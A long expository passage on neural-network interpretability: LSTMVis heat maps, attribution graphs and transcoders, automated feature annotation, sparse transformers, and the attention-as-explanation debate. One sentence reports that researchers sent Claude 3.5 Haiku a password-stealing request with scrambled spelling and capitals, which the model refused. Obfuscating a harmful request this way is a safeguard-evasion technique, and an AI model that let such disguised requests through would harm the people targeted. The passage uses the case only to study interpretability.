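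The heat map, however, changes. If states 1 and 2 are high during a phrase and state 3 is low, the first two rows form a solid block of colour. Swapping states 2 and 3, along with their weights, splits the block into two separate stripes. A viewer might think the two high states work together in the first picture but are unrelated in the second, although both pictures show the same network.

Visualisation researchers had described this kind of error long before LSTMVis. In *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*, Mackinlay (1986) proposed a criterion called expressiveness, which requires a graphic to encode all the facts in a chosen set and only those facts. His example of a failure is a bar chart of cars by country of manufacture, in which American cars have longer bars than the others. The longer bars suggest that American cars are longer or better,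 neither of which is in the data.

The criterion permits omissions because it applies only to the facts the user asked for. Mackinlay accepts a scatter plot that does not name the cars, provided the request allowed that omission. This fits the distinction that advocates of simple pictures need between leaving out something true and adding something false, such as a false order when an unordered set of states is drawn as ordered rows.

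Or does it? Mackinlay also allows a chart that lists the countries along an axis, because readers conventionally ignore the order of such labels. Someone used to neural networks might ignore the order of rows in a heat map in the same way. Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, take a stricter view, since different orders look different to the eye whatever convention the reader knows. They separate the data from its representation, meaning the particular form in which a computer stores it. Let r₁ and r₂ be two ways of storing the same data x, and let v be the method of drawing. Their principle of representation invariance requires

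v(r₁(x)) = v(r₂(x))

for every pair of representations. If a change in storage alone changes the picture, they say that the method has a "hallucinator", because it creates an impression out of nothing in the data. The heat map has one. The line plot avoids it, because all the states share the same axes and none of them comes first. The words do have an order on the screen, but the network reads them in that order.

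The argument counts only against heat maps whose rows follow the storage order. A designer could instead arrange the rows by a fixed rule that depends only on how the states behave, and the heat map would then be the same for any storage order. RNNVis, the tool presented in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017), groups the states by the words they respond to.

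The line plot also has a flaw that Kindlmann and Scheidegger call a "confuser", meaning that different data can produce the same picture. If one state has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 over three words, and another has 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their lines meet at the second word and the viewer can't tell which one continues upwards. States with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 would look identical. Giving each line its own colour would fix this, but if the colours follow the storage order, the picture depends on that order again.

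A confuser is a difference between two computations that does not change the picture. A picture with no confusers would show every difference between computations, which is more than giving readers enough detail to make the right decision. No display of a large network comes close to doing this, and Kindlmann and Scheidegger accept that designers may ignore a confuser that does not matter for a given application.

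### Filtering by hand and by machine

Making a visualisation less faithful to the network does not always make it easier to understand. Strobelt and colleagues tested automatic ways to reduce the number of lines in LSTMVis, including pruning the states and compressing them into fewer dimensions. They decided against both because users found the results less interpretable once the tool lost its connection to the data.

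Moving further from the network may not always make a visualisation easier to read. Compression leaves fewer lines in the picture, but each one is harder to interpret. A compressed dimension might be a mixture of 650 states, and a user who sees it rise has no simple way to say what rose. Filtering by threshold also removes lines, but the user can say exactly why each remaining line is there.

The evidence is thin, though, because the paper reports the finding in a sentence or two, without the number of users or any measurements. LSTMVis was also built for people who design or train networks, and a non-expert such as a landlord might have preferred the compressed version or no lines at all. Even the experts wanted some simplification. The first public version marked the "on" states in two redundant ways, and Strobelt and colleagues removed them after comments suggested that users did not understand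 them.

### What people found with it, and what it cost

The first trial used an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which each digit gives the number of brackets open at that point, up to four. Because Strobelt and colleagues made up the rules, they knew what the network ought to track. They selected a stretch at the fourth level of nesting, and several states appeared to be on only at that level. The matches were other stretches of various lengths at the same level.

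On newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases, and selecting the start of a verb phrase returned mostly verb phrases. Nobody had trained the network to tell the two apart. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot confirm or deny such a hypothesis. The user sees the 50 best matches but not the noun phrases that failed to match, and does not know how often a random stretch of newspaper would be a noun phrase.

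They therefore checked outside the tool, computing the set of "on" states for each multi-word phrase in an annotated collection and projecting these sets into two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions. This is much stronger evidence that the states distinguish the two kinds of phrase, but, as with Karpathy's line-counting cell, it does not show that the network's predictions depend on those states.

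The most persuasive case for LSTMVis comes from genomics. A researcher who had heard about the tool was training a network to predict where proteins bind to DNA, using a sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs. While looking at the network's states, he noticed that one layer used very few of the states available to it and that another showed artefacts from a poorly aligned part of the network. He used both observations to plan later experiments.

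A saliency map over the DNA could not have shown him an idle layer, because it colours only the input. He also did not have to suspect the fault before he looked. People on this side of the dispute have discoveries like this in mind when they object to choosing the relevant details in advance. It is still a single anecdote about an expert user, and the paper does not report whether repairing the layers improved the predictions. Counting the active states in each layer would also have revealed the first fault, but only if somebody had thought to do it.

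The website had about 5,600 users in its first week and about 19,500 page views after 300 days, and over 95 people copied the code to make their own versions. But only 10% of users tried the online demonstration, so it couldn't explain anything to the rest. Most of those who tried it stayed with the examples from the introductory video. Some of this low use is to be expected when a specialist tool becomes popular on social media.

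Scale is the more serious drawback. Strobelt and colleagues found that layers with more than 500 states became hard to analyse as a whole, and their own newspaper model had 650. Ming and colleagues criticised the line plot for the same reason. If a threshold left 20 of 650 lines, the same proportion would leave about 205 in each of Muse Glimmer's 52 layers. Even a user who filters by hand would still need to group or rank the lines that remain.

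## Two attempts to have both: layered displays and models built to be readable

One way out of the dispute is to design each display for a particular kind of reader. When Strobelt and colleagues designed LSTMVis, they divided the people who work with networks into three roles. Architects design new kinds of network or modify existing ones, and want to compare how the versions represent their data. Trainers apply a known design to a subject they know well, as the genomics researcher did with DNA. End users, the largest group, use a network someone else trained and may never want to see inside it. LSTMVis is for architects and trainers, so it could show every hidden state.

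On this view the landlord gets one sentence about exclamation marks and the engineer gets the hidden states. A landlord who discovers that the sorter marked a gas leak as routine will have to ask an engineer why, and the engineer will need to trace the landlord's sentence back to the numbers behind it. If two teams built the displays separately, there may be no way to do this, and nobody can tell whether the sentence summarises the detailed display or contradicts it.

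### Faithful first, simple afterwards

Herman proposes a procedure that would keep the two displays connected. The designer first builds the most faithful explanation the chosen format allows, however long it is, and then simplifies it for a particular reader as a separate step. In Herman's example, the designer fits a decision tree 40 questions deep to the network as closely as possible, then removes everything below the tenth question.

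Using two steps lets researchers measure how much faithfulness is lost at each one. Suppose the deep tree agrees with the message sorter on 960 of 1,000 messages and the shortened tree agrees on 870. The tree format accounts for 40 of the disagreements, and the shortening adds 90 more. A designer who had fitted a short tree directly would know only the total of 130. Researchers can also test the faithful step without recruiting anyone and run experiments on people only for the simplification.

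A tree cut down to ten levels by this procedure may match the network less well than the best tree of ten levels. The simplification also starts from a translation of the network into terms a person could understand, which is Herman's first step, and that translation can itself go wrong. The terms might be words and punctuation marks for a tree that sorts messages, but for the inside of a language model, somebody has to find the terms first.

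### A replacement with readable parts

The most developed layered display of this kind is Anthropic's attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output and how they influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one, mostly using an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

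One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". A graph of the model's own neurons (the single units inside its feedforward networks) would be hard to read, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a replacement for the feedforward networks, made of features that are mostly silent and that tend to respond to one recognisable thing when they are active. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. At layer ℓ it computes

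a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the running vector, and E and D are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so most entries in a_ℓ, the list of feature activations, are zero. The result ŷ_ℓ approximates y_ℓ, the output of the original feedforward network. Training minimises the squared difference between the two plus a penalty for active features.

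The copy is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for the research model has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a higher error, 21.7%, despite having 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token.

These figures come from feeding each layer the original model's numbers. When the replacement runs by itself, each layer also takes in the errors of earlier layers. In that test, the best replacement for the research model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

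Some of the loss comes from making the graph easier to read. A feature in this design reads the running vector at one layer but can write to every later layer, so it can replace a series of similar features. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a word to the output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for a replacement with a separate transcoder in each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapses into features at layer 1. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthen each other along the way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the shorter graph hides it.

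The method doesn't quite follow Herman's order. The penalty on active features and the cross-layer design both make the graph easier to read, but they take effect during training, before there is a faithful account to simplify.

### Making the replacement match on one prompt

A replacement that picks a different token half the time cannot explain a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between y and ŷ back at every layer and token as a fixed correction. They also record the attention weights from the original model's run, and the scaling factors that keep the running vector in a workable range, and hold both fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original.

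This exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right. If a faulty calculator gives 9 for a sum whose answer is 12, adding 3 will correct that sum however the calculator arrived at 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a curve approximation that is exact at one point and drifts from the curve on either side.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a reader who traces an output backwards has to stop there. This is good design because it shows readers where the explanation stops. Sometimes, though, error nodes make up most of what the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what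 had triggered the refusal. The replacement model was probably trained on little text like this, which is a problem for people who investigate failures, because they will often need to give it unusual text.

Holding attention weights fixed also leaves a different kind of information out of the graph, and no node marks the omission. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. The reason is probably that "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

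Ameisen and colleagues found the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these. They do not count the cases or offer a score for this loss comparable to the reconstruction error.

### Tracing influence and cutting the graph down

With the corrections added and attention fixed, influences can simply be added up. The influence of one feature on another is

influence of s on t = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. All the influences that arrive at t add up to the value that t compares with its threshold.

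Ameisen and colleagues use these sums to measure how much of a graph rests on error nodes. In an invented graph, the output receives 8 units of influence from a feature and 2 from an error node, and the feature receives 5 from an input word and 5 from a second error node. The word accounts for half of the feature's 80% share, or 40% of the influence on the output. The other 60% comes from error nodes, so the graph's replacement score is 0.4.

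A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit. It is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error node (80% for the output and 50% for the feature), with more weight given to influential nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. The layer-by-layer version scored 0.37 and 0.78, so reporting only completeness would make the two designs seem almost equally good.

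Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The program ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output, through all paths, and keeps the highest-ranked nodes up to a chosen share of that influence. It then prunes the connections in a similar way. With the default settings the number of nodes falls about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues show what different settings cost on a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group":

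| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They chose the default setting by hand to keep important paths in a graph that people can manage, and they call it arbitrary. But they publish the other settings beside it, as Gilpin and colleagues had advised, so readers can see that going from 137 nodes to 55 loses 13 points.

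Completeness is a calculation about the graph, however, and a stricter test is to run a model with only the selected features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) do this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, with two small open models. One task is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They measure the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one, and compute

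(gap with selected features − gap on corrupted input) / (gap in full model − gap on corrupted input)

If the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points, the corrupted input produces no preference and the selected features produce a gap of 1.2, the result is 0.30. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.30 when Chen and colleagues used their best method to choose 50 feature activations per prompt, and 0.43 when they kept 200. The same increase raised the average for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, from 0.34 to 0.55, with large differences between prompts.

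Chen and colleagues concentrate on sets of 200 or fewer features because they think people struggle to understand larger ones. At these sizes, about half or more of the model's preference was usually missing. They also found that some features matter little individually but a lot in combination, so ranking features by individual influence tends to discard them. Their "faithfulness" score measures only how much of the behaviour survives.

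An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features, so changing the pruning cannot reveal inactive ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. When the model invents a fact about somebody, the explanation may be that these features failed to become active. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", so they had to supply what Miller calls the foil themselves.

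### Grouping the features and naming the groups

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore combine nodes by hand into groups called supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so they group the three together. The finished diagram has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing that word's initial in the right place, and from those features to "say DAG". The researchers also tried to group nodes automatically, for example by the similarity of their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

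Ameisen and colleagues deliberately stop measuring before the final diagrams, which are the ones most people will look at. They do not score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as the features that recognise a maths problem in a sum, so nobody has measured how much is lost. They also leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

The names researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their names for arithmetic features, because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for any sum that ends in 5. They suspect that their labels for vaguer things, such as kinds of refusal, are worse.

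Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are subjective simplifications, and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, with no fixed standard for what counts as satisfying, and it applies to experts who knew the method well. The published examples come from that quarter. Still, few papers on visual explanation report a failure rate, and this one gives readers some idea of what to expect on a new prompt.

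Readers of the papers can also go from a simple diagram to the interactive graph behind it, and from a node to the texts that activate it. An end user can stop after reading the eight or ten boxes, while an architect can open them. This is the kind of layered display that Gilpin and colleagues wanted. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes time to learn, but say that nobody needs it to follow their results. Still, going from a few boxes to hundreds of nodes is hard, and a reader who cannot do it has to trust the person who drew the boxes.

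### Testing the diagram on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so any conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing features inside the original model and comparing the results with the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues group and name the features before they see these results, so they cannot adjust the diagram to fit.

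In the introductory example of "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Claude 3.5 Haiku has to finish a sentence that names the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, and it correctly adds "Austin". The diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" combines with "capital" to produce "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" group of features, the "Texas" group weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the "say a capital" group barely changed. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

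This is strong evidence that the model uses something like an intermediate step, because nobody could have worked out how to change the answer from Austin to Sacramento from a plausible label alone. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating beside the two-step route.

Other predictions matched the results less closely. For "36+59", suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model output 91.

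The tests are also less demanding than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct connection in the graph is almost certain to pass, because the graph and the test use the same fixed attention weights and much the same arithmetic. Only the effects further along are in doubt. The researchers also try each change over several ranges of layers and typically report the range with the largest effect. Switching features off is often not enough to alter an answer, so they push the features to negative values that the model would not produce by itself. Because they hold attention fixed, they cannot detect an influence that works by redirecting attention.

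In a broader check across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, and compared the directions in which the running vectors moved. The similarity was about 0.8 out of 1 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. A reader can therefore trust a single arrow between neighbouring layers more than a long chain of them, although long chains are the main thing a person cannot work out without the graph.

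### Letting software group and name

A researcher can take one to two hours to annotate a single graph. That limits the method to a few chosen prompts and leaves its least measured step to individual judgement. Several groups automated annotation in 2026, which required them to decide how to score it.

The simplest method is to have a language model describe and group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes. The model then sorts the descriptions into named groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, before merging or discarding groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

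Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups, 81% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22% for random groups. In a second test, which used texts instead of features, human and automatic groups both scored about 82%.

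The first result may reflect how the test scores groups more than how well people grouped the features. The test rewards groups whose members have similar descriptions. A person who groups features by their role in one prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues did with words that begin with D, could produce a more useful group but get a lower score.

Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the pipeline missed them, and in the third they were absent from the pruned graph. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

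This is impressive as a test of labour-saving, but it establishes much less about faithfulness. The researchers chose a task whose mechanism earlier work had already described, so they knew which group to look for. GPT-5 mini also had the original question and the model's three most likely answers. It might have used outside knowledge that Dallas is in Texas to assemble a "Texas" group because a sensible answer would need one. The suppression test makes it unlikely that the groups were simply invented. But the researchers did not test a model known to answer without the intermediate step, so nobody can say how often the pipeline would report that step anyway. The graphs could also have missed half of what the model did and still yielded 97 correct groups. On arithmetic, where researchers also know the mechanism, Patel and colleagues found the automatic labels too coarse to capture it.

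They then tried 1,000 Wikipedia passages without looking for a particular mechanism. A language model rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers reviewed ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the passage described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". The prompt didn't mention water, but the graph had groups for rivers, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

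Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by fixed rules, so a researcher can trace every assignment to a threshold and dispute it. Their program tests each feature on a few related sentences and records where it responds. In the original prompt, one feature in the Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is", which would have been the wrong label. On the other sentences it also responded to "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)".

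For the Dallas prompt, their program put 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A published human annotation of the same prompt put 21 features into five groups, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version covers more of the graph partly because it includes over 20 times as many features, which also gives a reader who opens one of its groups much more to look through.

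Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the groups could redirect the model's answer, this time without fixing attention. They started from prompts about the other 49 states and tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin". The automatic groups worked for 40 states and the human groups for 38. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, worked for at most six. These controls are better than most papers offer, because they show that the grouping mattered and not just the strength of the intervention.

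The method was less reliable elsewhere. It redirected 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs in questions about who wrote a book, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. For each pair, the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. With a similar search, random features reached 8% at most. The results therefore show that a suitable push exists, but not that the diagram predicts what an ordinary push will do.

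*ADAG* by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) removes one of the losses. It uses the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of training replacement features, so it has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes. It still holds attention fixed when tracing influence, as the Anthropic method does. For each neuron, it records which input words drove it and which possible outputs it promoted or suppressed, then groups neurons that match in both respects.

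ADAG's grouping method avoids putting neurons with opposing effects in the same box. With simpler methods, between 10% and 23% of the pairs inside a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with about 0.1% for ADAG. Arora and colleagues score a description of a group by having another language model predict the group's measurements from the description alone, so a description can score well only if it carries information about the neurons. Descriptions by people and by software did about equally well at explaining what drives a group, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The software's descriptions were better at explaining how a group affects the output, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for people's.

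The method has spread beyond Anthropic. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, free software that trains replacement models, describes their features and displays the graphs. They trained a replacement for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight processors. On small models, their graphs score about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Users can draw their own groups and test them on the same screen, so the faithful and simple layers appear together. The graphs still treat attention as fixed, which Draye and colleagues list as the next limitation to address.

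### Changing the model instead of the picture

All these displays start from a model that nobody designed to be readable. The other way to make a visualisation both simple and faithful is to build a model simple enough that a simple diagram of it is accurate.

In 2018 Rudin made the best-known case for building models to be readable. As *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* summarises it, she argues that models designed to be interpretable offer more faithful explanations than methods applied afterwards to an opaque model. A separate explanation cannot agree with the original model everywhere, she reasons, or people could use the explanation and discard the model. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, its reader cannot be sure about any case. For decisions with serious consequences, she would therefore use a model that people can read directly. She also denies that such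 models must be less accurate, but her evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. A short list of rules can do well on data like that, but nobody has written one that continues arbitrary text as well as a language model does.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought the idea to language models in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained a transformer in the usual way but forced most of its weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still perform a simple task when they replaced the activity of everything else with its average value. The parts they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

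One task is to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The diagram has about a dozen parts, all from the model itself, with no replacements or error nodes. Gao and colleagues also checked that the network relies on these parts, which Karpathy and colleagues had not done for their quotation cell. The circuit could perform the task without the rest of the network, and the network failed without the circuit.

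At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights is easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, around a thousandth of the number in Muse Glimmer. Their tasks were also small ones that they wrote themselves, and explaining how a model closes quotations does not make the whole model readable.

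Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this approach in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified with the same tests as any other explanation. Researchers had once described attention as inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on that. The circuits of Gao and colleagues meet this standard better than most, because they were tested by deleting parts of the network, which is the kind of test Jacovi and Goldberg ask for. The names given to neurons are still open to question, since a neuron called a "quote detector" might do something else on text outside the task.

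Ordinary models may also need less rebuilding than this work assumes. Arora and colleagues cite their own earlier finding, also from 2026, that circuits made of a standard model's neurons are about as compact as circuits made of learned features. But the neurons in a compact circuit can each respond to several unrelated things, so the circuit may be no easier to name.

The larger difficulty for someone explaining a failure is that the readable model is not the one that failed. Gao and colleagues have tried to get around this by training a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. They call the results preliminary. If this works, engineers could study a simple circuit and apply what they learn to the model in use. But the sparse model's diagram would be accurate about the failure only to the extent that the two models compute the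 answer in the same way.

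## Whether attention and saliency maps show what the model used

Attention maps and saliency maps take far less work to make than attribution graphs, and anyone who can run the model can draw one in moments. Each shows a sentence with some of its words coloured, and most readers will assume the darkest words are the reason for the output. In 2019 several groups tested whether that assumption holds for attention maps. Their conclusions sound opposed, but their measurements conflict less than their papers' titles do.

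### Making the two maps

An attention map colours each token t by its attention weight a_t, which is the token's share of the attention. The network has already computed this weight from the token's attention score s_t, so the designer only has to choose a colour scale.

A saliency map needs an extra calculation. Its usual ingredient is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output y changes when one number in a token's vector changes slightly. The gradient-times-input score multiplies each number in the vector e_t by its own gradient and adds up the results:

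g_t = Σ_d e_td × ∂y/∂e_td

The value g_t estimates the token's share of the output. The estimate would be exact if the output were a weighted sum of the input numbers, but real networks are more complicated.

A small version of the landlord's message sorter shows how the two maps can disagree. Each token's vector holds two numbers, the attention score s and the evidence v that the message is urgent. The output is y = Σ a_t v_t, where a_t is the token's attention weight, and the sorter marks a message urgent if y is above 0.5. For "Boiler is leaking !", y is 0.76.

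| Token | s | v | Attention weight | Gradient times input, weights fixed | Gradient times input, weights free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| leaking | 2.48 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −0.92 |
| ! | 0.69 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Attention ranks "leaking" first and the exclamation mark third. Gradient-times-input with fixed attention weights reverses their order, because the score is then a_t × v_t and "leaking" carries almost no evidence.

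The last column is calculated by the same method, except that the attention weights can respond to the change, which adds s_t × a_t × (v_t − y) to each score. "Leaking" now gets a large negative score, because raising its attention score takes attention away from the exclamation mark. If we delete "leaking" and let the other tokens share its weight, y rises to 1.75. If we delete the exclamation mark instead, y falls to 0.18 and the model classifies the message as routine.

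So even gradient-times-input can produce different maps. If a designer colours tokens by the size of the score and ignores its sign, "leaking" will be nearly as dark as the exclamation mark in one version and nearly white in the other.

### Different attention, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both predictions on tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a text. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards, followed by one attention layer.

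In the first test, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by two other measures, the size of the gradient-times-input score (with attention weights fixed) and the change in output after removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The two rankings of the boiler message agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so τ is 0.

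On film reviews from IMDb, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient ranking and about 0.30 with the removal ranking. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ with the gradient ranking was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ with the gradient ranking rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews.

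In the second test, they changed only the attention weights and kept the network's hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). One negative review contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The original map emphasises "waste", and a reader would naturally conclude that this word determined the output. An alternative map emphasises "was", but the output is still 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. Shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by 0.006.

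Such alternatives are easy to find because the output is a single number, and many combinations of weights give the same one. In the boiler message, y is still 0.76 with 87.3% of the attention on "is" and 12.7% on the exclamation mark. A long review allows far more combinations than a message of four tokens.

There were exceptions. When the network decided from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words, such as the name of the condition, determine the output in these cases.

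For networks of this kind, the results mean that an attention map alone cannot justify saying "the model called the review negative because it attended to 'waste'", though the model may still have used the word. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients as the ground truth for attention, and they acknowledge that the network might never produce the alternative weights on its own.

### What an attention weight points at

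The improvement with the simpler encoder suggests that the problem comes from the LSTM mixing information across words. Its hidden states at "waste" and "was" both contain information from the whole review. An attention weight measures how much the network drew on one of these mixed states, but the map displays that weight on a single word.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that training for classification does not encourage the hidden state to preserve the word at its position. They tried several remedies, including attaching the word's original vector to the hidden state, penalising the distance between the two, or also training the network to fill in missing words. They report that these changes make attention more credible as an explanation.

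But they count an attention map as faithful if it puts most of its weight on words a human reader would judge relevant to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this plausibility.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether attention identifies the hidden states, rather than the words, that matter to the rest of the network. This is the least anyone could expect of attention. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. To remove a hidden state, they set its attention weight to zero and scaled up the others so that the weights still summed to one.

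Removing the item with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention shows what the network used. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the network's decision, even though these networks typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. This may be partly because the text repeats information. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough for the decision.

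Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. When the items in the boiler message are ranked by attention, the label changes only after "leaking", "Boiler" and the exclamation mark have been removed, in that order. Ranking by the gradient of y with respect to each attention weight, which here is v, puts the exclamation mark first, and removing it alone changes the label.

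The real networks behaved similarly. In every model that mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention beat the gradient ranking. Attention often did better than a random order, and in models with no mixing it did about as well as gradients or better. When the network attended to individual words rather than sentences, any ranking could require removing a large part of a text hundreds of words long, which is too large an explanation for any reader to use.

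This is more persuasive evidence than the swapped weights, because it compares attention with an alternative that a designer could have used. It supports checking the dark words but not dismissing the pale ones, since the decision often depended on those.

### The reply: ask what the weights are good for

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to how Jain and Wallace swapped the weights. The attention layer and the rest of the network learn together, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network and chose new ones separately for each text, so they never produced a model that would compute those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also think attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. They point out that in question answering, the alternative weights tend to pick another occurrence of the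 correct word, which is hardly a rival explanation. One example, repeated in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", where "garden" appears twice.

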